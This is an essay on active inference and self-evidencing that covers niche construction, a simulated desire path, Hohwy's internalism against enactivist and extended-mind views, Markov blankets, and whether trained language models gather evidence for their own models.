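A rat that jams its temperature sensor changes only the reading, but animals can also change the world itself, sometimes for longer than they live. Earthworms are descended from freshwater animals and still have a freshwater animal's physiology after millions of years on land. As *Multiple routes to adaptation* explains, they produce so much dilute urine that they ought to dry out. They survive by working the soil in ways that let them take in water. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that they leave a layer of mucus as they burrow, which helps keep the soil moist.

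Biologists call this niche construction. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) defines it as organisms modifying their own and each other's niches, where a niche is the sum of the selection pressures on a population. Everything an organism does changes its surroundings slightly, so the definition includes only substantial changes that affect natural selection on some organism. For example, a beaver dam alters selection on many other beaver traits, from social behavior to vulnerability to disease. The dam can also outlast the beavers that built it, so later generations can inherit it as well as their genes. Laland and colleagues call this ecological inheritance.

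A beaver dam can change both the pressures of natural selection over generations (selective niche construction) and what an individual beaver encounters as it grows up and learns (developmental niche construction). Developmental niche construction also includes parental care.

Biologists agree that animals change their surroundings but disagree about whether evolutionary theory needs a separate process to account for it. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) presents both sides. The sceptics see no predictions from niche construction that standard theory couldn't also make. The advocate replies that what matters is whether biologists who use standard theory actually make them. Defenders of the free energy principle give much the same reply when critics call it a mere redescription.

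### A third way to remove a prediction error

*Shifting boundaries, extended minds* lists three ways for an agent to reduce prediction error. It can revise its predictions, point its senses at something else, or change the world to match its predictions. An earthworm in dry soil can't revise its expectation of water, because that expectation is built into its kidneys. On Hohwy's account, the worm's body is its model, so the worm produces evidence for that model by making the soil moist.

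Bruineberg and colleagues compare such an agent to a "crooked scientist" who makes the world fit the hypothesis. But the worm isn't deceiving itself, because the soil really is moist.

Lasting changes also affect what a bystander can infer. A hiker who finds a beaver dam has excellent evidence that beavers have lived there, but only weak evidence that any are alive now, since they might have abandoned the dam ten years ago. Fresh mud and newly cut wood would be better evidence of living beavers. An animal that self-evidences by building therefore has to keep repairing what it builds.

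### A simulated path

People who cut across a lawn on their way to work wear a trail in the grass, and the trail attracts more people. Bruineberg and colleagues simulated the growth of such a "desire path" with an active inference agent on an 8 × 8 grid. Each square can look open or closed, and the agent sees only the square it is on. It starts in the bottom left corner and expects to reach the top left corner without treading on closed squares. It has 16 moves per trial, and at each move it can go up, down, left or right, or stay put.

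The agent plans only one move ahead. It prefers open squares within reach that give easy access to the target. Because it minimizes expected free energy, it also explores squares where it doesn't know what it will see.

For each square, the agent counts how often it has seen "open" and how often "closed", and estimates the probabilities from the two counts. The counts start above zero, and the larger they start, the more slowly the agent learns. Seeing "closed" once lowers its probability of "open" from 50% to 10% if both counts start at 1/8, but only to 40% if both start at 2.

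The ground has counts too, and their ratio determines how often a square looks open. Each visit adds 1 to the square's "open" count, much as each walker flattens the grass a little more. A square that starts with an "open" count of 0 and a "closed" count of 1 will look open 80% of the time after four visits, but only 20% of the time if its "closed" count starts at 16. Larger starting counts make the ground slower to change, as they do for the agent.

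Bruineberg and colleagues combined a fast and a slow learner with soft and hard ground, but their paper reports the settings inconsistently. The slow learner's count is 2 in some places and 4 in others, and the counts for the two kinds of ground are 1 and 16 in the captions but 1/8 and 1,024 in the text.

| Agent | Ground | Path after four trials | Free energy over 32 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | Hard | Follows the open route that was already there | Lowest of the four |
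| Fast learner | Soft | Opens a shortcut but keeps to the old route | Rises sharply, then settles |
| Slow learner | Soft | Wears a clear shortcut | Falls slowly |
| Slow learner | Hard | Finds no open route, and at most begins to wear a path | Stays somewhat raised |

The fast learner avoids a closed square after stepping on it once, so it never discovers that its own step made the square more open. The slow learner keeps heading straight for the target because a few closed squares aren't enough to change its expectations. In soft ground, its steps open the squares faster than it can learn that they are closed, so it makes a path without knowing it.

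The agent with the lowest free energy barely changed its environment. It learned a stable world and followed the route it found. The fast learner on soft ground did worse because it kept altering the ground it was trying to predict. Changing the world helped only the slow learner, whose free energy fell on soft ground but stayed high on hard ground. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the lowest free energy is a property of the agent and environment together, and does not necessarily occur where the agent has adapted best to a fixed world.

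They also plotted the agent's beliefs and the state of the ground in a shared two-dimensional space that captured 98% of the variance. The two lines always end at the same point only because each is measured as a distance from its own final value, so their directions are more informative. The fast learner and the soft ground came to move in the same direction. The slow learner and its ground never did, although they made the clearest path. So an agent can improve its surroundings without its beliefs aligning with them.

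The result depended largely on the rule that walking on a square always made it more open, which the agent prefers. If walking had turned the squares to mud, the slow learner would have ruined its own route. The simulation shows that an agent can shape its world to its advantage by accident, if the world happens to respond in the right way. An agent that knew how its steps affected the ground could choose a route and then wear it on purpose. Bruineberg and colleagues left this knowledge out because they wanted to see whether a path would emerge without a plan.

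### Inherited places

A desire path also helps people who had no part in making it. *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* (Ramstead, Constant and colleagues, 2019) points out that a stranger can follow the path across a park without knowing the neighborhood.

*A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) takes its main example from bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil. Adults crack palm nuts with a stone on an anvil of stone or wood, and leave behind hammer stones, bits of shell and oily stains, some of which last for years. Young monkeys need a long time to learn the technique, and watching adults isn't enough. The litter draws them back to the right places and gives them something to practise with. Constant and colleagues argue that the site guides the young monkeys' attention to what matters, so their brains have less to work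 out.

How far an animal should trust such a trace depends on how it came about. Shells pile up only where somebody has cracked nuts, so they are evidence that the place works, whereas a footprint shows only that somebody walked there. Suppose 100 people have crossed a park by the same path, but only the first 10 knew the way and the other 90 followed the trail. The path looks as if 100 people had chosen it independently, but it reflects the judgment of only 10. The crowd has double-counted the evidence by treating the followers' footprints as further evidence that the path is useful. If the first 10 were going to a café that has since closed, the other 90 have kept the path clear for nothing. Constant and colleagues speculate that a niche that draws attention too strongly becomes maladaptive, because an organism and its environment come to fit each other during development only if each has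 some tendency to learn from the other.

Two simulations from 2026 are relevant to shared niches. In *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026), agents on a social network communicate with their neighbors, create new things for others to observe, and adopt some of what others have created. Cohesive groups formed, and creations spread through only some parts of the network. The groups mirrored clusters already in the network, so the result is better evidence of how culture follows existing ties than of how those ties arise.

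*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) has a control that the other simulations lack, though it doesn't use active inference. Its agents used 0.05 units of energy to release a chemical into their surroundings. In a sham condition, they used the same energy but released nothing. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the chemical had built up in the real condition and was absent in the sham one. The complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 in both conditions and hadn't grown in either, so the agents had changed their environment but made no use of the change. The paper's explanation is that their genomes drew on a fixed set of symbols, which limited what could evolve, so changing the environment seems to matter only when agents are able to respond to the change.

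### Whether a park learns about its visitors

Constant and colleagues went further in 2018 and claimed that "both niche and phenotype are self-evidencing". Their argument starts from the Markov blanket. Its definition doesn't specify which side is the animal, so one can swap the labels. The walker's actions then become the park's sensations, and the park's effects on the walker become the park's actions.

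Constant, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Extended active inference*, write out the free energy from the park's side. Let μ be the walker's internal states and a the walker's action. The state of the ground encodes a "belief" q(μ) about the walker, and

F = KL[q(μ) || p(μ|a)] − ln p(a)

This has the same form as the walker's own free energy. The last term is the surprisal of the action. If 80% of visitors take the shortcut and 1% walk through the flowerbed, the surprisals are 0.22 and 4.61 nats. Constant and colleagues equate low surprisal with a strong affordance, psychologists' term for an action that a place makes possible. But how often people do something is a poor measure of what a place makes possible. By this measure, a fire exit that nobody has used would be a very weak affordance. A modeler could instead calculate the probability of using it during a fire, but would first have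 to know what the door is for.

Swapping the labels is legitimate wherever there really is a Markov blanket, but it doesn't show that the park believes anything. The 2018 paper also offers a proof that agent and niche minimize their free energy together when they are synchronized, but the proof covers only the case in which each exactly mirrors the other, and the extension to other cases is informal. In the accompanying simulation, two songbirds listen to each other, and the one with less precise beliefs about the song learns from the other. This is a good model of one animal learning from another, but each bird's environment is another bird that has its own model, unlike a lawn.

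In the desire path simulation, the rules for updating the agent and the ground look almost identical, since both add 1 to a count. But the agent adds to "open" or "closed" depending on what it sees, while the ground adds only to "open", so the agent can never make the ground less open. The agent also uses its counts to decide where to go next, while the ground makes no decisions. Bruineberg and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their environment as "merely reactive" and noting that it doesn't try to lure the agent anywhere.

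The idea that the park gathers evidence for its own existence has a further problem. A lawn is usually covered in grass. If it maintained that state as a rat maintains a body temperature of 37 °C, it would resist wear from walkers. It does to some extent, because grass grows back, but the path runs where the grass has not recovered. The path is a better candidate, since it lasts only as long as people use it and people use it because it is there, although the walkers still do all the predicting.

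The environment could be said to "learn" in a weaker sense, by merely carrying a record. In a simulation of a burning fuse, *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* found that the environment's state tracked the flame's position better than the fire's internal states did, but this is only correlation. *Scale-free Niche Construction* compares the surroundings to a scratchpad where agents store what they would otherwise have to remember. This comparison is more helpful because a scratchpad holds information without inferring anything from it.

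Ramstead and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that "active" and "sensory" are only statistical labels, but they argue that a niche must appear to learn because it consists of things that have Markov blankets and each minimize free energy. If those things are other animals, each may well predict its neighbors. It doesn't follow that the niche as a whole predicts anything, just as a crowd may have no shared plan even if everyone in it has their own.

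By 2020, Constant and colleagues had retreated from the stronger claim. They call the symmetry a modeling "analogue" and write that the layout of a niche "will look as if" it learns, though they still use the symmetry to argue that parts of the niche can belong to the mind. This weaker version is harmless and may help someone simulate an animal and its surroundings with one set of equations, but it makes a park self-evidencing only in a figurative sense.

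### Comfortable traps

Constant and colleagues expected niche construction to improve the fit between organisms and their surroundings on average and over time. They admitted in 2018 that they had considered only its positive feedbacks, and in 2020 they excluded harmful results, such as the build-up of feces, from what they call the cognitive niche. But harmful results are common. Laland and colleagues mention climate change and deforestation, and they cite models in which niche construction allows a trait that standard theory would expect to be harmful to spread through a population.

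Some niches are harmful because they are predictable. *From intention–behavior gap to dietary affordances* applies active inference to people who want to eat sustainably but don't. Shops stock the unsustainable food, and people know what it will cost and how dinner will turn out. They may believe, often correctly, that the sustainable meal would take longer or go wrong. Choosing the familiar meal keeps risk and ambiguity low, while much of the harm from eating unsustainably falls on other people.

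A niche can also harm its builder. Suppose a woman's injured back has healed, but she still expects bending to hurt. She moves everything in her home to waist height and has her shopping delivered. Her days now go as she predicts, without pain. After a year her muscles have weakened so much that bending does hurt. She has made her false belief true without tampering with her senses. Hohwy defended self-evidencing by arguing that a self-serving model still has to be accurate. Her model is now accurate, but making it so has left her worse off.

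If she is 99% sure that bending will hurt, curiosity won't lead her to try it, because she can expect to gain at most 0.06 nats of information, which is far too little to outweigh the pain she predicts.

Retreating to a predictable place can protect an agent as well as trap it. The simulated agent that shut itself in a safe room was well off there because the enemies it was escaping were real. One way to tell whether a retreat is a trap is to ask what would happen if the niche failed. Earthworms depend on moist soil, and Constant and colleagues note that they never evolved the kidneys they would need without it.

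An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh this drawback. One rat has a thick coat that keeps it warm on 90% of nights anywhere. Another has a thin coat and a nest, and is warm on 99% of nights in the nest but only 20% outside it. Under a model that gives "warm" a probability of 0.9, the first rat's average surprisal is 0.33 nats. The second rat's is 0.13 in its nest and 1.86 without it. The nest therefore gives lower average surprisal than the thick coat as long as the rat is without it on fewer than about 11% of nights. Measuring surprisal only while the nest is standing would miss the risk of losing it.

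Measuring surprisal over a longer period identifies traps that eventually lead to high surprisal. It doesn't identify the woman's if her home stays the same and she never has to leave it. Calling her situation a trap then requires a standard other than surprisal, such as her health or what she would want if she knew that her back had healed. A physiotherapist who persuades her to bend a little further each week, under supervision, gives her evidence she doesn't get at home, where everything is arranged so that she never has to bend.

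## Whether self-evidencing puts the mind inside the brain

The woman who moved everything in her home to waist height relies on her shelves to keep her days predictable, so one could count them, along with her brain and body, as part of the system that gathers evidence for itself. In the paper that introduced self-evidencing, Hohwy argues instead that the mind ends at the sense organs and the spinal cord, which puts her shelves and most of her body, including her back, outside it.

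Philosophers call this kind of view internalism. Its opponents include enactivists and philosophers who think that the body, or tools such as notebooks, can be part of a mind.

### From evidence to seclusion

Set out in steps, Hohwy's argument is:

1. Everything the brain does, including perceiving and acting, is a way of minimizing prediction error.
2. Minimizing prediction error is self-evidencing, because a model that explains its input gains evidence from that input.
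3. Self-evidencing requires an evidentiary boundary, with the model and its evidence on one side and the hidden causes of that evidence on the other.
4. An agent can only infer what lies beyond this boundary.
5. So the mind is secluded from the world, and can't rule out that something quite different is causing its sensory input.
6. In people, the boundary runs through the sense organs and the spinal cord.
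7. So the mind is in the nervous system, and the rest of the body, tools and other people are outside it.

Someone could accept that the mind is secluded without accepting that it is in the nervous system. Hohwy grants that prediction error could be minimized by a system made of any material, including a brain combined with other equipment. By his standard, for example, a cochlear implant should count as a sense organ, because it does the ear's job of turning sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve.

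The world can still affect a secluded mind, and a brain cut off from the world would have no prediction errors to correct. Hohwy calls the mind secluded because the brain has to work out what is there from its own input. He thinks this is as true of a human brain as of a crude system whose model barely reflects its surroundings, because extra detail and speed only add more inference.

The pattern Hohwy took from Hempel doesn't by itself put the boundary at the senses. In the burglar example, the boundary ran between the footprint and whoever made it, far from the householder's eyes. To move it to her eyes, Hohwy has to add that her evidence consists of activity in her sense organs. That is plausible if the evidence belongs to a brain. But someone who thinks it belongs to a person, who can see footprints, could accept the whole account of explanation and evidence and still deny that the boundary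 lies at the senses.

### Being a model and having one

The philosophers Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld think Hohwy has tied the free energy principle to the wrong theory of perception. In *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, they point out that the principle concerns how a whole organism stays alive and applies even to bacteria. They accept the principle but reject a separate theory, which goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, that perceiving resembles testing a hypothesis.

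Kirchhoff and colleagues' reading depends on Friston's remark that an agent does not *have* a model of its world but *is* one. Suppose a sailor has a chart of a shallow harbor and a flat-bottomed boat suited to it. An expert could learn something about the harbor from either, but the sailor uses only the chart to find out how deep the water is. Kirchhoff and colleagues think an organism is a model in roughly the way the hull is. A fish's physiology reflects the water it lives in, so the whole fish is a model of its niche, and it need not also contain a representation of the water.

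Hohwy replies that an agent also has to contain a model, because the causes of its sensory input interact. A woman reaching for her phone in a drawer, for example, has to allow for the things that may be hiding it and for her own finger movements. He argues that she can predict what she will see and feel only if her brain represents these causes and how they affect one another.

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld think an organism mainly needs to know what to do, and that an accurate picture of the world isn't enough. Someone falling downstairs could predict the whole fall correctly and still break their neck. They also discuss Hohwy's example of a person sinking in the sea with something heavy tied to their feet. The person needs to be ready to cut the rope with the knife in their pocket. On this account, perception prepares an organism to act, as when being too hot makes a cold shower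 attractive.

This is a good objection to treating perception as a search for truth for its own sake. It is a weaker objection to inner models, because the sinking person can't see the knife and has to remember it is there. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld suggest that skills and a well-organized environment may explain much of our planning and imagining, but they leave open whether some of it requires representations.

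They also reject the premise that an agent can only infer what lies beyond its boundary. They accept that a Markov blanket separates an organism from its environment, but deny that it hides the environment from the organism. Their example is Huygens' two pendulum clocks, which synchronize through the beam they hang from. One could say that each clock infers the state of the other, but mechanics explains everything the clocks do without any appeal to inference. There is also no reason to treat one clock as the agent and the other as its world.

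The clocks show that a system can have a Markov blanket without performing inference, but a rat might still perform inference. A rat that goes to the button it pressed yesterday isn't synchronizing with anything it can currently sense.

### Clark's middle position

Andy Clark, the philosopher in the 2012 conversation about the dark room, agrees with Hohwy that the brain infers the causes of its input, but he denies that this cuts us off from the world. In passages that Hohwy quotes, Clark says that we perceive the world itself, not an internal hypothesis about it, and that inference puts us in close touch with it.

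Hohwy answers that having some samples of rainfall and their average is very different from having the rain. That is true, but Clark doesn't claim that perceivers contain what they perceive. A rain gauge measures the rain through the water it collects. Similarly, a person may see a burglar through inference, and what they see is still the burglar.

Hohwy's later paper *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) reports that Clark considers scepticism a distraction in this debate and thinks embodied accounts of the mind are unlikely to escape it either. For him, the real question is whether the brain builds a rich inner copy of the scene and uses it to plan what to do.

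His best-known example is a baseball player catching a high ball. Suppose the ball has horizontal speed u and will land after T seconds, and ignore air resistance and the player's height. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the strength of gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing place is u(T − t). If the player is standing at the landing place and looks up at the ball at an angle α, then

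tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [u(T − t)] = gt / 2u

This increases at a constant rate. If it speeds up, the ball will land behind the player, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. The player can therefore catch the ball by moving to keep the rate constant, without working out where the ball will land. Players seem to use this trick or a similar one, in which they keep the ball's image moving in a straight line. Clark concludes that sensing here keeps the player coupled to the ball, rather than supplying data for an inner copy.

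Hohwy says that the player predicts the straight line and moves to remove any error. This simple model may well be better than a complicated one, since all that matters is how well it keeps prediction error down in the long run. But he also says that this method works only because the player's brain already models many other things, such as the ball's spin and the wind. The formula contains none of these. Hohwy may be right that players model them anyway, but catching the ball isn't evidence that they do.

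An experimenter could get better evidence by turning out the lights while the ball is in the air and asking players to walk to where it will land. Players with an inner model of the ball's flight should be fairly accurate, but those who only keep the image moving steadily would have to guess.

### Brain, body or notebook

In the 2017 paper, Hohwy defines internalism as the view that all perceiving and thinking take place within the Markov blanket. He points out that Clark is an internalist too by this definition. But Clark also defends the extended mind, and the definition leaves open how much the blanket encloses.

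Clark and David Chalmers made the case for the extended mind in 1998 with two imaginary people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers where it is, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always uses. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is part of his mind.

Hohwy doubts that the notebook does the same job, because it doesn't exchange predictions and prediction errors with Otto's brain the way levels of the cortex do with each other. He thinks Otto simply has beliefs about the notebook. Otto expects what he reads in it to be accurate, so he gives it a lot of weight and favors plans that involve consulting it. Inga's memory shapes what she expects to see on the way to the museum, but she doesn't represent it as one of the causes of what she will see.

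This is a real difference between the two, but it doesn't separate the mind from everything else. Someone who knows that she forgets names will write them down at a party. She represents her memory as a cause of what will happen, yet her memory is as much a part of her mind as Inga's is of hers. Hohwy himself says that the brain has beliefs about itself. So the fact that an agent models something doesn't show that the thing is outside the agent's mind.

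Hohwy's other main argument is about which system keeps prediction error low in the long run. A hunter with a gun may reduce it very effectively while a tiger is charging, but the hunter and the gun don't keep it low together for years. He thinks the system that does is most likely the ordinary biological organism. A few pages later, he says instead that it is the organism's *nervous system*, but his argument supports the whole organism better. The standard example of a variable that stays within narrow limits is body temperature, while brain activity changes from moment to moment. Hohwy could reply that the brain keeps the temperature steady, but then the brain matters because of what it controls rather than because its own states are the most predictable.

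He proposes to rank the candidates by how well each keeps returning to a limited set of states, which means by their entropy. This has a mathematical difficulty. Adding a variable to a system whose states one can list never reduces its entropy, because

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) ≥ H(X)

The healthy rat's temperature has an entropy of 0.36 nats. Adding an unrelated variable that spends half its time in each of two states raises the entropy to 1.05 nats. So the smallest system always has entropy at least as low as any larger one that includes it. Hohwy avoids this result by requiring that the set of states be "not too small", but he doesn't say how small is too small, and most of the ranking depends on that threshold.

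He ends the mind at the spinal cord because that is where the brain's predictions about the limbs meet signals from stretch receptors in the muscles. This could be a good reason, but it depends on a process theory that experiments might refute. If the brain sends motor commands rather than predictions, the spinal cord loses its special role in the argument.

Some tools last long enough to pass Hohwy's test. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe a spider that detects flies only through the vibrations of its web. The web is part of the spider's surroundings, but it also carries vibrations to the legs much as an eardrum carries them to the inner ear. Because the spider depends on webs all its life, the case for extending its boundary to include the web is stronger than the case for extending a hunter's to include a gun.

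### Blankets within blankets

In a simplified example, one signal crosses several boundaries. A heat lamp affects a rat's skin, the skin affects its temperature receptors, the receptors affect a relay in its spinal cord, and the relay affects its brain. Each link matches the one before it 90% of the time, and the lamp is on half the time. The table shows the probability that the brain registers "warm".

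| What an observer knows | If the lamp is on | If the lamp is off |
|---|---|---|
| Only the state of the lamp | 70% | 30% |
| The skin is warm | 76% | 76% |
| The receptors register "warm" | 82% | 82% |
| The spinal relay registers "warm" | 90% | 90% |

Once the observer knows the state of any link between the lamp and the brain, the lamp's state makes no difference to the probability of the brain's state. The skin, the receptors and the relay each separate the brain from the lamp, so each can serve as the boundary. Which one does depends on what the observer already counts as the inside. Otto's notebook can also serve as a boundary, since it stands between his eyes and whatever he wrote down.

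Kirchhoff and colleagues welcome this result. They think a living thing consists of Markov blankets within Markov blankets, from parts of cells up to the whole organism and out into its local environment, and that these boundaries are neither fixed nor stable. They therefore reject a single boundary at the edge of the nervous system.

Hohwy sees that his own account has the same consequence. The cortex is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below. The levels above the lowest one still have input to explain and hidden causes to infer, so together they form a smaller agent inside the larger one. The same reasoning can be repeated at every level. Hohwy objected to the extended mind partly because Otto's notebook would be outside one boundary and inside another, which would make two overlapping agents, but the lowest level of Otto's cortex is also outside one boundary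 and inside another.

Van Es (2021), in *Tools for Thought*, considers this an outright contradiction in accounts like Hohwy's, because they require one part of the brain both to represent another part and not to represent it. But the two requirements are compatible if they concern different systems, since a level of the cortex can be outside one system and inside another, just as a chair can be to the left of a table and to the right of a window. The difficulty for Hohwy is that "inside" then means inside whichever system one has chosen, and the mathematics doesn't determine which system to choose.

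One of Hohwy's suggestions is to draw the mind's boundary according to the question being asked. Explaining why Otto walked through the park rather than along the main road may require mentioning what was in his notebook, while explaining why he blinked requires mentioning only a few nerves. This is sensible, but it makes the boundary depend on what an observer wants to explain. Hohwy admits that giving priority to the nervous system "will thus require some further argument".

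### A statistical tool or a physical boundary

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri (2022) object that writers on the free energy principle have mistaken a statistical tool for a physical boundary. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as part of a method for reasoning with networks of variables. A modeler uses a blanket to identify which variables she can ignore.

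The four critics call blankets of this kind "Pearl blankets" and use "Friston blankets" for the boundaries that are supposed to separate real agents from their environments. A Pearl blanket belongs to a model, and a modeler who includes different variables may find a different one. The claim that a rat itself ends at its blanket assumes that the rat has the same structure as the model. Bruineberg and his co-authors argue that this requires extra philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't establish.

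Pearl's networks also differ from agents in a technical way, which Hohwy mentions in his 2017 paper. The networks contain no loops, but an agent's actions change its surroundings, which change its sensations, which change its actions. A modeler can remove the loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each moment. The blanket then separates variables at particular times, and treating it as a lasting boundary around an animal takes a further step.

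In his 2026 book, Hohwy says that published replies by Friston, Clark, himself and others deal with this and similar criticisms. Defenders of the principle can say that the statistics reflect a physical fact. For example, a cell's surroundings affect its interior only through its membrane, and Kirchhoff and colleagues say that a cell without its Markov blanket would cease to exist. Alternatively, defenders can accept that the blanket is part of the scientist's model, as Ramstead and colleagues do when they deny that the principle is a claim about what things really are.

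Treating the blanket as a physical fact works well for the cell, but biologists found the membrane with microscopes and chemistry, and they have independent reasons to think it matters, since the cell dies without it. The rat's skin, receptors and spinal relay are equally physical, so knowing that blankets are real doesn't tell us which of these three encloses a mind. Treating the blanket as part of the model avoids this objection but leaves Hohwy without an argument, because a scientist's choice of variables can't confine a mind behind its senses.

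### What an evil demon would have to do

Hohwy concedes that no agent can rule out a deceiver, such as an evil demon, who fakes all its sensory input. Enactivists often treat this as a sign of a mistake and hope that giving action a larger role will help. Hohwy asks whether it does in the 2017 paper.

Action helps us find things out. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined an observer inside a cube with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors cast another five on a second wall. The shadows move in matching pairs, which suggests that each pair has a common cause. But the philosopher Elliott Sober points out that this inference assumes a common cause is more likely than coincidence. It would be better to intervene. If holding one shadow still makes no difference to the other in its pair, the first isn't causing the second to move. The observer still couldn't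 rule out a demon that was the common cause of everything they saw.

But action limits what the demon can do. Suppose a woman presses a button on her remote control, expecting to feel the button and then see the news. If the demon doesn't supply these sensations, her prediction errors will grow, and on Hohwy's account she will eventually cease to exist. A demon that wants to keep her going has to detect what she is trying to do and respond in time. It learns what to produce from her actions, while she learns what to expect from its responses. Hohwy compares them to Huygens' pendulum clocks, which synchronized when hung from a common support.

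He concludes that the woman is right about a good deal. He suggests that by "arm" she means something that tends to go up when she greets a friend and is harder to lift when she is tired. If her predictions keep coming true when she acts, something in the demon's machinery must have those relations to other things and to her. She is wrong, or at least ignorant, about what that something is and about the demon's motives. A passive observer would be less protected against error, because it could fit almost any input by revising its model.

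The argument has some large exceptions. Hohwy sets aside a demon that guesses right by luck, and one that knows the laws of nature and the starting conditions so well that it never has to respond. The woman has no evidence that she isn't facing one of these demons. So she can't be sure that her actions influence anything outside her, though if they do, she knows something about how it works.

Even in the favorable case, she may have lost what she cares about most. A "friend" who waves back and answers her questions has the right relations to everything else, but the demon could produce all that without anyone being there, and her model of how her friend behaves would still be accurate.

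Hohwy overstates the scepticism in another way. He says that nobody has any justification for a perceptual belief, because the evidence can't rule out the demon. Yet he calls the householder's belief in a burglar well justified, although the footprint couldn't rule out hoaxers. By that standard, someone who starts out thinking a demon very improbable can be justified in believing that she has a television. Her low prior for demons still needs a defense, but that doesn't mean she has no justification.

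The enactivists Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli argue that keeping a brain alive in a vat would require equipment so like a body and an environment that the brain would be embodied. Hohwy agrees that the equipment would be needed, but says that the brain would still have a boundary and could still be wrong about what was beyond it. He seems right about this. Drawing the boundary more widely wouldn't do much to prevent such errors, since a demon could surround a whole living body with fakes, and someone could change the address in Otto's notebook. Clark's view that scepticism does little to show where the mind is is therefore well supported.

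### Solitary and embedded

In the 2026 book, Hohwy describes self-evidencing agents as "epistemically solitary, yet causally embedded in the world". He says he is suspicious of philosophies that emphasize only our connection to the world or only our detachment from it. This leaves less to disagree about than his first paper did, because Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld also think that organisms and their surroundings affect each other across a real boundary. They would still object to "epistemically solitary", since they think an animal with the right skills can directly pick up what it needs to know.

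Other enactivists disagree with him more deeply. Nave rejects the free energy principle itself, while van Es keeps it only as a scientist's tool within an enactivist account. He and Kirchhoff tried to express the enactivist idea of autonomy in the principle's mathematics. The mathematics could capture how a living thing distinguishes itself from its surroundings, but not its precariousness, meaning that its processes would run down if they stopped supporting one another.

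So the mathematics leaves out something that enactivists consider essential, but it doesn't favor Hohwy either. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, the condition for a Markov blanket is

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Exchanging μ and η leaves the condition unchanged, so the condition can't determine which side has a mind. It also doesn't determine how much information gets through the blanket. If every link between the lamp and the rat's brain were perfectly reliable, the brain's state would match the lamp's every time, and the skin, receptors and relay would still be blankets.

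To conclude that the mind is secluded, Hohwy has to add that the internal states are hypotheses and that the blanket states are the only evidence for them. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld have to add that an organism has a basic concern to improve its grip on its situation. They criticize Hohwy for taking an agent's goals for granted, but the equation contains neither this concern nor his hypotheses.

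Experiments could help with the part of the dispute about inner models. If a rat's brain activity kept track of a lamp that was switched off and out of sight, and guided the rat back to it, that would be good evidence that the rat has a model of its cage as well as being a model of it. It wouldn't show whether the rat's body is part of its mind, because enactivists and internalists could both accept the result.

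## Whether a trained sequence predictor gathers evidence for itself

A sequence predictor is trained to assign probabilities to the possible next items in a sequence. Language models, the best-known kind, predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They write by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Part of Hohwy's account is that an agent contains a probability model. This is literally true of language models, because engineers build them to output probabilities, whereas philosophers dispute whether it is true of a rat.

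On the most general version of that account, which Da Costa and colleagues themselves call a "tautology", a language model trivially self-evidences, and so does a computer running a spreadsheet. A more demanding version requires that the system raise the evidence for its model, that its outputs change its later inputs, and that it last because of the result. A rat in a cold cage meets all three requirements. It learns which button turns on the lamp, pressing that button warms the rat, and the rat may freeze if it gets this wrong.

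"Language model" can mean several things, and they do differently on these tests. It can mean a network in training, while its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, are still changing. It can also mean the fixed network that training produces, or an agent with tools and notes that a company may deploy using that network. Finally, it can mean a line of models in which newer ones replace older ones, such as the GPT series.

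| Candidate | Raises model evidence? | Do outputs change later inputs? | Does it last because of the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Roughly, as its predictions improve | Only if it trains on the model's own outputs | Only if engineers abandon runs that go badly |
| Fixed trained network | No, though its predictions can adapt within a text | Yes, while it is writing | No |
| Deployed agent | Sometimes, by looking things up and keeping notes | Yes | Only if its operator arranges this |
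| Line of successive models | Usually | Yes, but slowly | Yes, through developers' decisions |

### Prediction loss and model evidence

Language models first train on large amounts of text to reduce their loss, the average surprisal of the next token. The log probabilities of the separate tokens add up to the log probability of the whole text:

ln p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂|x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

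For an exact Bayesian predictor, this sum is the log model evidence. Such a predictor starts with a prior p(θ) over the possible settings θ of its model. It makes each prediction by averaging over all the settings, weighted by how probable they are given the text so far. Each prediction therefore equals the probability of the text including the new token, divided by the probability of the text before it. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except

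p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁, …, xₙ|θ) p(θ) dθ

which is the definition of model evidence.

A simple example is a text containing only the letters A and B, where θ is the probability of an A and every value of θ is equally likely at first. For the text AAB, the predictor assigns the three letters probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, whose product is 1/12. Averaging θ²(1 − θ) over all values of θ also gives 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The total surprisal is 2.48 nats, or about 3.6 bits. Da Costa and colleagues point out that maximizing model evidence amounts to finding the shortest description of the data, which here is about 3.6 bits long.

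Ordinary training keeps a single setting of the weights instead of averaging over all settings. An engineer who fitted θ to AAB would choose 2/3, which gives the text a surprisal of 1.91 nats. This is lower than the 2.48 nats from averaging only because the engineer used the text to choose the setting. Log evidence is accuracy minus complexity, and the usual loss measures only accuracy. Raffa and Acciai's *Free Energy Principle and Active Inference in Neural Language Models* likewise describes these systems as reducing prediction error through statistical learning, not explicit Bayesian inference.

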